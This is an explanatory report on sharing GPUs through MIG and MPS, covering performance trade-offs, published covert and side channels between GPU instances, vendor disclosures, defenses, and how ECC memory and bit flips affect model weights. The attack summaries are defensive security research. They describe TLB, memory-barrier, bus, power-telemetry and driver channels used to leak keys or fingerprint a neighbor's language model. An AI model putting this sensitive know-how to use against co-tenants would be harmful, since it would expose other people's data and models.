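A program that needs slightly more memory than one instance size provides has to use the next larger size. On the 96 GB H100, a simulation that needed 16 GB did not fit in a 12 GB instance, so it ran in a 24 GB one and left a third of that memory unused. Dividing the same card into seven instances also left 15% of its SMs unused.

Small instances can make the average request slower even if they protect it from interference by other workloads. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) used an A30 to test a service that runs short functions on demand. Turning on MIG increased average latency because some functions, including a recurrent neural network, ran much slower on the smaller partitions.

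Jiang, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Data Movement-Aware GPU Sharing for Data-Intensive Systems*, show what happens when one tenant can't use another's idle capacity. On an A100, they ran database queries, which spent most of their time waiting for data from the host, beside a model that converted text into lists of numbers for searching. They compared each workload's speed with its speed on a GPU of its own:

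| Sharing method | Database queries | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | 7.3 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
| MPS | 14.2 times slower | 1.01 times slower |
| MIG | Protected from interference | 1.7 times slower |

MIG gave the fairest result for these two workloads, but the text model was slower under MIG because it couldn't use the SMs that the queries left idle.

An operator can change the MIG layout to fit new demands, but this interrupts the affected tenants. Darzi and colleagues built a controller that enlarged instances, moved workloads and limited disk traffic when the inference service became slow. It reduced the share of late requests from 16.4% to 11.1% but lowered throughput by 3%. Each layout change took 18 seconds on average. The tenant had to pause during the change and might then have to reload its model. A service that must answer within 200 ms would need a second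 copy to take its requests in the meantime.

Choosing a suitable layout can still reduce slowdowns. *MISO* (2022) ran jobs briefly under MPS, used the results to predict the best MIG layout, then switched to it. With this method, 80% of jobs took less than twice as long as they would have on a whole A100, compared with 30% under MPS alone.

### When MPS completes more work

MPS has an advantage when workloads need different amounts of hardware at different times. *An Analysis of Collocation on GPUs for Deep Learning Training* (2022) found that MPS generally gave the best performance for training jobs that shared a GPU. When one job finished, the others could use the resources it released, which MIG would have left idle.

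MIG often does slightly better than MPS when several copies of the same program run at once. On the H100, running seven copies at once completed about 1.4 times as much work as running them one after another on the whole card, averaged over the programs and sharing methods. Seven MIG instances usually outperformed MPS, except on a fluid-dynamics program and the quantum-computing simulation, which benefited from more bandwidth than a small instance provides. *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025) also found MPS close behind MIG, and more than twice as efficient as sharing without MPS.

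MPS offers this flexibility without guaranteeing bandwidth or, in its usual form, containing faults. That may be acceptable for one team's batch jobs, where total output matters more than the slowest request. It is riskier for a service with deadlines, even if the typical request is fast. In *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC* (2025), small programs shared a GH200 with mobile-phone base station software. Median latency under MPS was within about 10% of that under MIG, while time-slicing added about half a millisecond, but medians don't show how late the slowest requests are.

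Better scheduling can recover some of the lost predictability. Mosaic's scheduler estimates how much each background kernel would delay the high-priority job, and starts the kernel only if the job is still expected to meet its latency target. In tests, the 99th-percentile latency stayed below the target or very close to it. The scheduler needs measurements of each kernel running alone, so it suits a company's own workloads better than unknown code from tenants. For some pairs of jobs, the scheduler also had to hold back the background work so much that sharing a GPU no longer saved money.

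## Can information leak through the memory system that partitioning is meant to divide?

Researchers have sent data from one GPU instance to another through the memory system, and on an H100 they could tell which language model was running in a neighboring instance. They did this by measuring small delays in their own programs, without reading the other instance's memory.

Information can leak between MIG instances through the memory system, although NVIDIA's guide describes each instance as having "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". A 2023 study showed a leak through the last-level TLB, which the instances share. A 2026 study found another in the L2 cache, which NVIDIA does divide.

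### An undivided store of address translations

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, first had to work out how the TLB is built, because NVIDIA publishes almost nothing about it. Timing alone was a poor guide because, on an A30, the access times for the TLB's three levels overlapped. Nearly every memory access took less than 850 clock cycles if its translation was in any of the three levels. When the translation was missing, the access took more than 1,250 cycles.

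They instead used the fact that the hardware doesn't update the TLB when a page table entry changes. They had the GPU load a translation into the TLB, ran other memory accesses, and then changed the page table so that the same virtual address pointed to different data. If the program still read the old data, the translation had stayed in the TLB, and if it read the new data, the other accesses had pushed the translation out. Studying the hardware this way required control of the host and its driver (version 470.63.01), but the attack that followed needed no special privileges.

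Zhang and colleagues worked out which SMs share each part of the TLB by running the two kinds of access on different SMs. On the A30 and A100, each pair of SMs has its own first-level TLB. Each larger cluster of SMs has its own second-level TLB, and MIG always assigns a cluster to a single instance. All the SMs on the card share the third-level TLB, which consists of two halves. It has 4,096 entries, four times as many as in Li and colleagues' simulation.

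When the researchers repeated the tests inside GPU instances, the third level looked the same as on the undivided card. Accesses in one instance also pushed out translations belonging to another.

A tenant can detect only that one of its own translations has disappeared, which it infers when its next access takes at least 400 cycles longer. That delay is enough to carry a message, and it can also slow down ordinary programs.

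### A covert channel on a commercial cloud

Zhang and colleagues imagined a trojan hidden in a machine-learning framework, the library a tenant uses to build and train models. The trojan can read the tenant's model but can't send it out openly. A receiver runs in another GPU instance on the same card. The trojan disturbs one half of the shared TLB to send a 0 and the other half to send a 1, so the receiver can distinguish either bit from no transmission.

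After tests in their laboratory, they tried the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out GPU instances. They opened several accounts and managed to place three of their own tenants on one A100. The sender and the receiver each had a quarter of the card, and the third tenant had half.

| Card and activity | Rate (kilobits per second) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A30 in the laboratory | 31.5 | 0.21% |
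| A100 in the cloud, no other work | 31.4 | 0.23% |
| A100 in the cloud, third tenant training an image model | 31.3 | 0.22% |
| A100 in the cloud, sender's own instance training an image model | 25.4 | 0.47% |

Pauses between bits made the channel slower but more accurate. In the laboratory, the fastest error-free transmission ran at 18.0 kilobits per second.

The third tenant's training had almost no effect because ordinary programs rarely need the third level of the TLB. With 2 MB pages, each cluster's second level can cover 64 GB of memory, and no instance on these cards had more than 40 GB. The trojan was therefore nearly the only program using the shared level. Training in the sender's own instance did interfere, mainly because the trojan and the training program took turns on the same SMs.

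At 31.4 kilobits per second, the channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8 milliseconds, which makes it a serious threat to passwords, keys and short documents. Leaking the 2.48 GB of weights in a one-billion-parameter model would take about a week.

An attacker without a trojan learns much less, since most programs hardly use the shared TLB after they start. But Zhang and colleagues could identify which machine-learning framework another tenant was using from its startup activity. From one instance of an A30, they recorded which parts of the shared TLB were busy during the first 30 seconds of training in another. A classifier trained on 100 recordings of each of six frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, always identified the right one, even when they changed the image model and the training data. They call this result preliminary. The framework's name isn't very sensitive,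 though it may indicate which ready-made container image the tenant is using.

### Memory barriers cross the divided L2 cache

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) asked whether dividing the L2 cache stops every attack that depends on it. They ran most of their tests on an 80 GB H100 with driver version 560.35.03.

Gu and colleagues first looked for evictions, which the usual cache attack relies on. They filled all of one instance's L2 cache, ran reads, writes and kernel launches in another instance, and checked whether any of the cached data was gone. None was, so MIG blocks this kind of attack.

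Researchers found one exception to the partitioning. When a program ends, the driver destroys its context, and the GPU then empties the L2 caches of all instances. An attacker would struggle to learn much from this because most programs create and destroy a context only once.

Gu and colleagues then looked for other kinds of interference. In one MIG instance, they ran a kernel that only counted upward and used NVIDIA's profiler to record its requests to the L2 cache. The profiler recorded about 2,000 requests when the other instance was idle and about 43,000 when a program there launched one kernel after another. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, although the counting kernel had not issued any.

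A memory barrier controls the order of memory operations. A GPU may finish a program's reads and writes in a different order from the one in the code, which can cause errors when threads work together. For example, one thread may write a result and then set a flag to signal that the result is ready. If the flag becomes visible first, another thread may read the old result. A barrier between the two writes makes the GPU finish the first before it starts the second.

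Programmers can apply a barrier to one block of threads, the whole GPU, or the whole system, including the host. In Gu and colleagues' tests, GPU-wide and system-wide barriers affected the other instance, but barriers for a single block did not. They concluded that launching a kernel on an H100 automatically issues such GPU-wide or system-wide barriers, and that each one triggers an operation in every instance's part of the L2 cache. They inferred this from counters and timing, but kernels that issued barriers directly produced the same effect.

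A tenant usually can't run the profiler on a shared card, so a practical attack needs another way to detect the barriers. Gu and colleagues found that barriers slightly slow memory reads in the other instances. When a neighbor launched kernels constantly, one type of read took about 0.7% (11 clock cycles) longer. Ordinary reads slowed by a similar amount, but their timing varied too much for single measurements to be reliable.

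The slowdown can carry information even though it is too small to matter for performance. A covert channel based on it reached 1.57 kilobits per second, about a twentieth of the rate through the TLB. Sending an encryption key through this channel would take about 0.16 seconds, and sending the one-billion-parameter model would take nearly five months.

### Why dividing storage does not divide every operation

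Information can leak through the TLB because MIG does not divide its last level, so two tenants can compete for the same entries. The L2 cache is divided, and no tenant can store anything in another's part, but information can still leak because some operations reach the whole cache.

An ordinary read or write specifies an address. Each address belongs to one instance's part of the cache, so the hardware sends the request only there. A barrier applies to all of a thread's earlier reads and writes rather than to one address, so the GPU has to make sure they have all finished, wherever they are. On an undivided card, that could be anywhere in the L2 cache.

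The measurements suggest that an H100 still sends barriers to the whole cache after an administrator has divided it. This seems unnecessary, because an instance's writes to GPU memory can only pass through its own part of the cache. The GPU also empties all the caches when a program ends, which fits this explanation because the command to empty them also applies to the whole cache.

This makes isolation harder to test. An engineer who checks only whether one tenant can push out another's data would find the H100's L2 cache secure. A complete test would also need to cover commands that order, clear or synchronize memory, many of which NVIDIA documents only briefly. If a future repair gave each instance a fixed share of the TLB, tenants could no longer push out each other's translations, but a command that cleared the whole TLB could still produce a signal.

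### Recognizing a neighbor's language model

Barriers are frequent enough to reveal information about a language model, because every kernel launch on an H100 causes one. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 launches while GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, answered one prompt. The time between launches depends on how long each calculation takes, so models with different designs produce different timing patterns.

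To test whether an attacker could recognize these patterns, the researchers chose 20 small language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each model, they recorded the delays from a neighboring instance 300 times, using varied prompts, and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both wrong identifications and missed ones, was 94.3%. Random guessing would score about 5%.

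The classifier could not name a private model that it had never encountered, although it might recognize a public model of the same design.

The pattern also shows how much text a model reads and writes. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, using relatively long kernels with more time between launches. It then writes its answer one token at a time, using many short kernels in quick succession, so this stage lasts longer for longer answers. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gu and colleagues determined the exact number of tokens with 97.4% accuracy.

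Prompt length is harder to estimate because extra tokens add little time when the model processes them together. The researchers could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with just over 90% accuracy. With Llama 3.2 1B, the first stage was so short that prompt length was very hard to estimate.

They tried the method on other programs too:

| What the attacker tried to identify | Possible answers | F1 score |
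|---|---|---|
| The social network that a search program was exploring | 5 known networks | 98.4% |
| Whether a traffic-camera image showed light or heavy traffic | 2 | 83% |
| The prompt given to a mixture-of-experts model | 20 known prompts | 99% |

The last result comes closest to revealing what a user wrote. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its specialized parts, called experts, so the work it does depends on the words in the prompt. All 20 prompts had the same number of tokens, so the classifier could not have told them apart by length. But Gu and colleagues chose prompts that used the experts differently, and the classifier had already been given examples of each one. Reading an unknown prompt would be far harder.

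The accuracy figures for language models also assume that the victim handles one request at a time. A server that processes several requests together reveals less, because the attacker can detect that answers of certain lengths have finished but can't match them to particular prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that single requests are common under MIG because tenants with heavy traffic use larger hardware, which is plausible for the small, lightly used services that MIG suits best.

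Other tenants make the signal noisier, because the attacker can't tell whose barriers caused a delay. With two additional workloads each launching 3,000 kernels per second, the covert channel's capacity fell by half, to 0.77 kilobits per second. Gu and colleagues tested model identification only on a card with no other workloads, so their accuracy would probably be lower on a busy one.

### Activity patterns and memory contents

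Neither study recovered a prompt, an answer or a model's weights from another tenant's memory. The attackers did not get past the address barriers between instances, and they observed only the timing of their neighbors' use of certain hardware. The same was true of Nazaraliyev and colleagues' attack on the GH200, which used the movement of memory pages between CPU and GPU.

Activity patterns can still be sensitive. A tenant's choice of model may show what they are working on, and an attacker who knows the model can prepare inputs that exploit its known weaknesses. Some services choose a different model for each type of request, so the model's identity gives a clue about the request. Text lengths also give clues, since a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary, while a short prompt with a long answer suggests a writing task. These leaks are small for most tenants, but a company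 that needs to hide which model it uses can't rely on an H100 instance to do so.

The contents of memory are safe from these attacks only if the tenant's own software contains no malicious code. A trojan inside the tenant's program can read everything that the program can, and it can send that data through the TLB or by launching kernels in a pattern, even if the program's network access is blocked. An operator who uses MIG to confine untrusted code should therefore assume that the code can pass short messages to a colluding program on the same card.

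### Disclosure, fixes and defenses

Zhang and colleagues reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published in November 2023. By then NVIDIA had released a newer generation of cards. Gu and colleagues cite Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023) for NVIDIA's position that Hopper cards mitigate side channels through both the TLB and the cache.

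That document describes the H100's confidential computing modes, so it is weak evidence that NVIDIA also fixed the TLB for ordinary GPU instances. The claim about the cache is hard to reconcile with the barrier results. Gu and colleagues couldn't test the claim directly because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combines MIG with confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists only modes that give a virtual machine one or more entire GPUs. Confidential computing turns off the performance counters that the profiler needs, but an attacker can time memory reads without them.

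Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the barriers on June 30, 2025. On July 25, NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings secret for three months, and it lifted the embargo on October 13. It gave them no details of any fix for Hopper cards. The attack worked equally well with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025.

NVIDIA told the researchers that Blackwell cards have stronger isolation between instances, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. That would make the attack harder, but an attacker can often compensate by taking more measurements. The researchers did not test a Blackwell card.

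The older A30 and A100 leak less through barriers. Barriers still cross between instances on those cards, so a covert channel works, but launching a kernel doesn't issue a barrier. A neighbor therefore can't use barriers to follow a language model's activity unless the program often copies data or frees memory, which does issue them. The H200 behaved like the H100. Replacing A100s with H100s may close the leak through the TLB, if NVIDIA's claim covers ordinary instances, but it will open a new one through kernel launches.

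Gu and colleagues also notified AMD because its MI300X can be divided in a similar way, though they had no AMD card to test. AMD investigated and said it would publish a notice advising customers to keep following established practices against side-channel attacks.

Operators can protect the TLB with software. Zhang and colleagues built a program that runs in its own small GPU instance and monitors the shared TLB level for unusual activity. When it detects any, it floods that level with its own accesses so that the receiver can't read the message. The program disrupted the covert channel, and another tenant's training run took about 79 minutes with or without it. But the program occupies an instance that the operator could rent out, and its constant monitoring uses extra power.

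A tenant can hide its kernel launches in a similar way by renting a second instance and issuing barriers from it at random. Adding the barriers to the main program would avoid the cost of the second instance, but barriers slow memory operations much more in the instance that issues them than in other instances.

Another option is to combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which leaves fewer launches to observe. Some engineers already do this for speed. Spector and colleagues, for example, ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model as a single kernel. But rewriting a program this way takes a lot of work, especially if it depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which are built from short kernels.

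## Can information leak through the clocks, bus, driver and host memory that partitions share?

Information can leak between GPU instances through the driver, the bus to the host, the card's power reading and the hardware that moves data out of host memory. Researchers have also sent messages by changing the speed of the memory clock, but only under MPS, on a card that doesn't support MIG.

Attackers can observe these shared parts by timing their own programs, as they do with the TLB and memory barriers. They can also read telemetry, the figures on power, temperature, clock speeds and bus traffic that NVIDIA's software often provides to users without administrator rights. An operator can block telemetry but can't easily stop tenants from timing their own work.

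### Clocks, video engines and the bus

In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues built covert channels through five parts of the GPU outside the SMs and their caches. They reported the channels to NVIDIA in February 2024.

| Shared part | Sharing mode in the test | Highest rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | MPS | 0.5 |
| Video encoder | MPS | 0.5 |
| Video decoder | MPS | 2 |
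| JPEG engine | MPS | 2 |
| Bus to the host | MIG | 6,800 |

In this study, only the bus channel worked across GPU instances. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say the study also bypassed MIG through GPU memory, but its memory-clock tests all used MPS on an RTX 3080, a consumer card.

In those tests, the RTX 3080 ran its memory at 405 MHz when idle and at 9,251 MHz as soon as a program launched a kernel, even an empty one. The sender controlled how long the clock stayed high, and the receiver read the clock speed from telemetry. Miao and colleagues argue that dividing the memory between tenants wouldn't stop this, because all the memory would still share one clock. The same may be true of cards with MIG, but the channel would be of little use on a busy card, because any other tenant that ran kernels continuously would keep the clock high and hide the message. Even without interference, a 256-bit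 encryption key would take more than eight minutes to send.

MIG should close the channels through the video and JPEG engines wherever each instance has its own engines, as on the H100. Under MPS, researchers checked five times per second how busy the video decoder was and could tell with 89% accuracy which of 40 websites with videos someone was visiting. The JPEG engine also gave clues about which image model a tenant was training, because larger models take longer over each batch and request new images less often.

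For the bus test, Miao and colleagues divided an 80 GB A100 into seven instances. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, copies took longer when more instances were copying at once. A sender in one instance could therefore signal a 1 by copying data and a 0 by pausing, while a receiver in another timed its own copies. At 6.8 kilobits per second, 3.3% of the bits were wrong. Slowing the channel to 93 bits per second lowered the error rate only to 2.2%. At the faster rate, the sender could transmit an encryption key in about 0.04 seconds, but would need to add some repetition to correct errors.

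Bus traffic can also reveal which model another instance is running. In one attack, the victim kept its model's weights in host memory and fetched them during inference. The attacker, in a separate instance, read the card's bus traffic from telemetry every 20 milliseconds. A classifier then identified the victim's model from 12 candidates 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

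The attacker would get much less information if the weights stayed in GPU memory. The candidate models included BERT and GPT-2, which fit in the smallest A100 instance, so an operator would have little reason to keep their weights on the host. The result matters more for large models that don't fit in their instance, but Miao and colleagues didn't test any.

### One power reading for every tenant

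The card's single power reading changes with each tenant's work. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied what such readings reveal about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They recorded power and temperature about seven times per second for two minutes while a model ran. Classifiers used these recordings to identify the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91% for image models. The classifiers could also identify how many layers a model had.

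Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the attacker and the victim have separate MIG instances, but their data-center measurements came from an A40, which doesn't support MIG. They also let the card cool before each recording, which an attacker on a busy machine couldn't do.

In a later study, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a container one small instance of an 80 GB A100 and no administrator rights. A program in the container could still read the power use of the whole card.

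They then tried to infer a user's age from that reading. They used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts language model that condenses part of the earlier conversation into a fixed-size set of numbers called the recurrent state. This state affects which experts the model uses, so the same text from two users can activate different experts if their earlier messages differed.

The attack turned those choices into differences in running time:

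1. The model processed the same public text for the victim's conversation and for several copies of a reference conversation, all in one batch.
2. If the victim's conversation activated experts that the reference conversation didn't, the GPU had more work to do.
3. The batch then took longer, and the card's power use stayed high for longer. In a validation test, the average difference was about 1.1 seconds in runs of roughly half a minute.
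4. The attacker compared the delays for four reference conversations with those of people whose ages were known.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 60 fictional people from a synthetic dataset. The age estimates were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. With direct access to the model's expert choices, the error was 7.6 years, so inferring them from the power reading lost very little information. The error rose to 9.6 years in a second test, in which one unprivileged account both sent the public text and read the power, and the model kept its complete record of each conversation.

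This setup gave the attacker unusual advantages. The attacker could repeatedly add text to the victim's conversation, which a normal service wouldn't allow. The first test took more than five minutes per person, and the researchers removed the other instance from the card beforehand. In both tests, the observer ran on the host rather than in a neighboring container. The estimates were also wrong by nearly ten years on average, so they reveal little about any one user. Still, the study shows that the power reading can carry information about what someone wrote and about which model a tenant uses.

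When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. Fu and colleagues' container test shows that operators can't assume telemetry is already disabled. They used a 2024 driver, so newer versions may behave differently. An operator can check by trying to read the GPU's power draw from inside a tenant's container.

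### How Grace Hopper moves busy pages

The GH200 introduces another shared part because its GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. This helps with data that doesn't fit in GPU memory, but each access takes longer. The machine therefore looks for pages, or small blocks of memory, that the GPU uses often, and moves them closer:

1. A program on the GPU reads data from the CPU's memory.
2. A hardware counter in the GPU records accesses to the surrounding 2 MB region.
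3. When the count reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU alerts the driver.
4. The driver copies the most recently used 64 KB page in that region to GPU memory, sometimes together with nearby pages.

The program keeps running while the driver does this. On an otherwise idle machine, it usually makes 20 to 30 more accesses before the page moves.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested whether MIG divides the counters. One process accessed a page 254 times, just below the threshold. A second process then accessed many other pages, and then the first made its last two accesses. If the page moved, the GPU had kept its counter. Once the second process had used about 360 to 380 pages, the first process's page usually did not move, because the GPU had reassigned its counter. The result was the same on the undivided GPU and with the two processes in separate GPU instances.

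Further tests showed that the whole GPU has only 256 counters, in eight groups of 32. A page's physical address determines its group. Filling a particular group takes more than 256 randomly placed pages, probably because some groups fill up sooner than others.

The counts also remain after a program ends. The driver clears them only when a program starts on an idle GPU, and a busy shared card may rarely be idle. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a page in the same 2 MB region as a victim's could use the remaining counts to estimate how often the victim accessed the region, to within 5%. They present this as a direction for future attacks and give few details, so it's weaker evidence than their other results.

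### Leaks through the counters and the driver

The shared counters can carry messages between instances. To send a 1, the sender uses enough pages to displace the receiver's counter, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The receiver reads the bit by checking whether its own page moves. This channel reached about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when it used two groups of counters. At the lower rate, sending an encryption key would take 0.03 seconds.

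A second channel uses the driver, which moves memory pages for every tenant. When a program needs a page that isn't available to it, the resulting page fault goes through a queue that all tenants share. Some memory operations also hold locks that the driver needs before it can move a page. A sender can therefore delay the receiver's page by giving the driver other work. This channel reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half of the runs because the sender couldn't control the delay precisely.

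The researchers also used both shared parts to identify a neighbor's program:

| Program to identify | Possible answers | Shared part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPU benchmark | 10 | Counters | About 94% |
| NVIDIA sample program | 25 | Driver | About 94% |
| CPU benchmark | 25 | Driver | About 89% |
| Language model | 20 | Driver | About 94% |
| Language model on a different cloud | 20 | Driver | 72% |

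The counter-based attack works only if the victim's data starts in host memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to change how the benchmark programs allocated memory before they could identify the programs. Most AI software allocates GPU memory directly, so its normal work would hardly affect the counters.

The driver attack has no such requirement, because every program uses the driver when it starts, allocates memory and shuts down. An attacker can also prepare on a different machine, with some loss of accuracy. In the last test in the table, the researchers trained the classifier on a machine at CloudLab, a research platform, and used it on a commercial Lambda machine with a different driver version. Accuracy fell from 94% to 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

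However, much of the signal came from the burst of activity when a model loaded. A service may load its model once and then run for weeks, so an attacker who arrived later would miss that burst. Identifying a model from its normal activity would probably be harder.

The CPU result means that a tenant can leak information without using the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the leak to a lock that Linux takes when a program changes its memory map. But they describe the lock as delaying page movements only within the same process, so it doesn't explain how one tenant's work delays another's page. The tenants may be competing for something else in the operating-system kernel. The measured accuracy holds whatever the cause, but an operator who fixed only that lock might not stop the leak.

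### Estimating the length of a prompt

The estimate of text length, which was off by 4.6 tokens on average, also came from delays in the driver. The researchers tested it on one model, Gemma 3 1B. It counts the prompt and the answer together, although they describe it as estimating prompt length. The 20 prompts had 8 to 18 tokens each and the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mostly measured the length of the answer.

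Several features of the test made this easier. The model handled one request at a time and took about 39 seconds to write 128 tokens, or roughly three tokens per second. A typical server would run a model of this size much faster, leaving the attacker less time to measure each token. The attacker also recognized the end of an answer by a pattern that looks like a program shutting down, which a continuously running server wouldn't produce after every request. The test recordings seem to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so accuracy on new prompts is uncertain.

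### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA gave Nazaraliyev and colleagues two reasons for not treating their findings as a security issue: the leak is coarse, and tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors.

The researchers answer that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink connection, because work in the driver can delay another tenant's page even when the tenants have separate links. Their answer is convincing for two tenants on one GPU, since both depend on the same counters and driver no matter which link carries the data.

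NVIDIA's first reason is weaker for the covert channels than for the side channels, which reveal only a program's identity or an approximate length. A malicious program sending 8,500 bits per second through a covert channel could leak a password almost instantly.

The tenants ran in containers, which share one driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Separate containers with separate GPU instances are therefore the strongest isolation available between tenants sharing that machine's GPU. Other servers can use vGPU, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that *MIGraine* (2026) found leaks through page faults even between instances in separate vGPUs.

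### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is to block tenants' access to telemetry. This would stop attacks that read the card's power or bus traffic, and the operator could still monitor the card from the host. However, tenants would lose information that helps them tune their programs. Fu and colleagues note that Linux similarly restricted access to CPU power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys.

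Reducing how often tenants can read telemetry would help less. The video-decoder attack needed only five readings per second, and Chaudhuri and colleagues' power attack about seven. An operator would have to make the readings so infrequent that they would be of little use to tenants.

Blocking telemetry doesn't stop a program from timing its own copies or memory reads, so the bus covert channel would still work. Less precise GPU timers would make such attacks harder. But an attacker can time many operations together to make a small delay visible, and developers need precise timers to find the slow parts of their programs.

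Fixed shares of the bus would prevent one instance's copies from delaying another's. Miao and colleagues expect this to reduce performance but didn't measure by how much. In Tang and colleagues' tests, one A100 instance copying alone reached 21.1 GB per second. A fixed seventh of that would be roughly 3 GB per second, so loading a 10 GB model would take over three seconds instead of half a second, even if the other instances were idle. That might be acceptable for a service that loads its model once, but not for one that fetches weights during every request. Miao and colleagues suggest adjusting the shares dynamically, which would waste less bandwidth but might still let some information leak.

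On machines that support them, separate drivers would remove the most direct competition between tenants. However, the drivers still depend on shared host software that manages the GPU, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays might move there. They didn't test this, and *MIGraine*'s result suggests separate drivers aren't a complete solution.

An operator could also turn off the automatic movement of busy pages on a GH200. This would stop both covert channels there, since each relies on the receiver's page moving. Programs that allocate GPU memory directly would lose little or nothing. Programs that depend on the feature could become much slower, because direct writes to host memory peaked at about 340 GB per second in earlier tests, roughly a tenth of the speed at which an H100 reads its own memory. Tenants would still share the driver, so they might detect each other's activity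 by timing other requests, such as memory allocations.

A better long-term fix would be to divide the counters in hardware, as MIG already does with the L2 cache. The GPU has eight groups of counters and at most seven instances, so each instance could have its own group. However, a tenant with many busy pages would run out of counters sooner. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend dividing the counters but don't estimate how much this would slow programs down.

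Noise can be added without new hardware, as Zhang and colleagues did for the shared TLB by giving up one small instance. The drawbacks would probably be greater elsewhere. Noise on the bus would use bandwidth that tenants need, and noise in the access counters would keep displacing their counts, so fewer busy pages would move to GPU memory. Noise in the power reading would require extra work on the card, which would use electricity and could push the card to its power limit.

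Monitoring for attacks has to run on the host. Some detection tools check the GPU's performance counters for suspicious patterns, but MIG gives each instance its own counters, so a tool in the victim's instance is unlikely to detect an attacker in another. A host-level tool could monitor all instances together, but it would need to distinguish an attack from ordinary copying or heavy use of host memory.

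Tenants can reduce some leaks themselves. A model that fits in GPU memory produces little bus traffic and doesn't need page migration. Processing several requests together also helps. For models with a recurrent state, Fu and colleagues advise clearing or recomputing that state between sessions and protecting it as carefully as the original prompt. None of these measures stops a malicious program in the tenant's own instance from sending data out.

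An operator can avoid sharing a card's counters, power reading and bus connection by giving each tenant a whole GPU. But containers on the same host would still share a driver, and separate GPUs can still leak information through the host's memory controller. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a channel that sent 20 bits per second.

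## What does error-correcting memory fix, and who is affected when it fails?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory repairs single flipped bits before a program can use them. When it finds damage that it can't repair, an A100 or H100 usually stops only the program that read the damaged data, and tenants in other GPU instances keep working. Some errors spread further and can make every tenant on the card lose its running work. ECC can't detect a wrong calculation, because it only checks whether data has changed since the GPU stored it.

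### What one flipped bit does to a model

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so a GDDR6 card refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds. A worn or faulty cell may lose its charge sooner, which flips the bit. Radiation can also flip bits, and an attacker can flip them by rapidly accessing neighboring rows.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for the fraction, which sets its exact value within that scale. If the lowest fraction bit flips in a weight of 0.0625, the weight becomes about 0.06256, a change of 0.1%. If the top exponent bit flips instead, the weight becomes 4,096. Most weights in a neural network lie between -1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is always 0, so flipping that bit multiplies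 an ordinary weight by 65,536.

A single number that large can ruin every calculation that uses it. In *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), one such flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The researchers caused those flips on purpose and looked for the most harmful bit. Only one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so a random flip usually does less damage.

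However, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are not truly resilient to random bit flips, even when their average accuracy makes them look resilient. A tenant can't conclude from a good benchmark score that its model's weights are intact.

### One, two and three flips

NVIDIA's cards use SECDED, a type of code that corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. It adds check bits, each recording whether a certain group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

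A small version shows how this works. Suppose the memory has to store the four data bits 1011. The hardware puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit block and sets the other four bits as follows:

- Bit 1 makes the number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even.
- Bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Bit 4 does the same for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- Bit 8 does the same for the whole block.

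The stored block is 0110 0110. When a program reads it, the hardware counts the ones in each group again. If one of the first seven bits has flipped, the failed groups' numbers add up to its position. If bit 6 flips, for example, groups 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6.

| Flipped positions | Block as read | Failed groups | Ones in the whole block | What the hardware does | Data the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
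| None | 0110 0110 | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 0110 0010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back | 1011 |
| 6 and 7 | 0110 0000 | 1 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0100 0000 | 2 | Odd | Flips bit 2 | 0000 |

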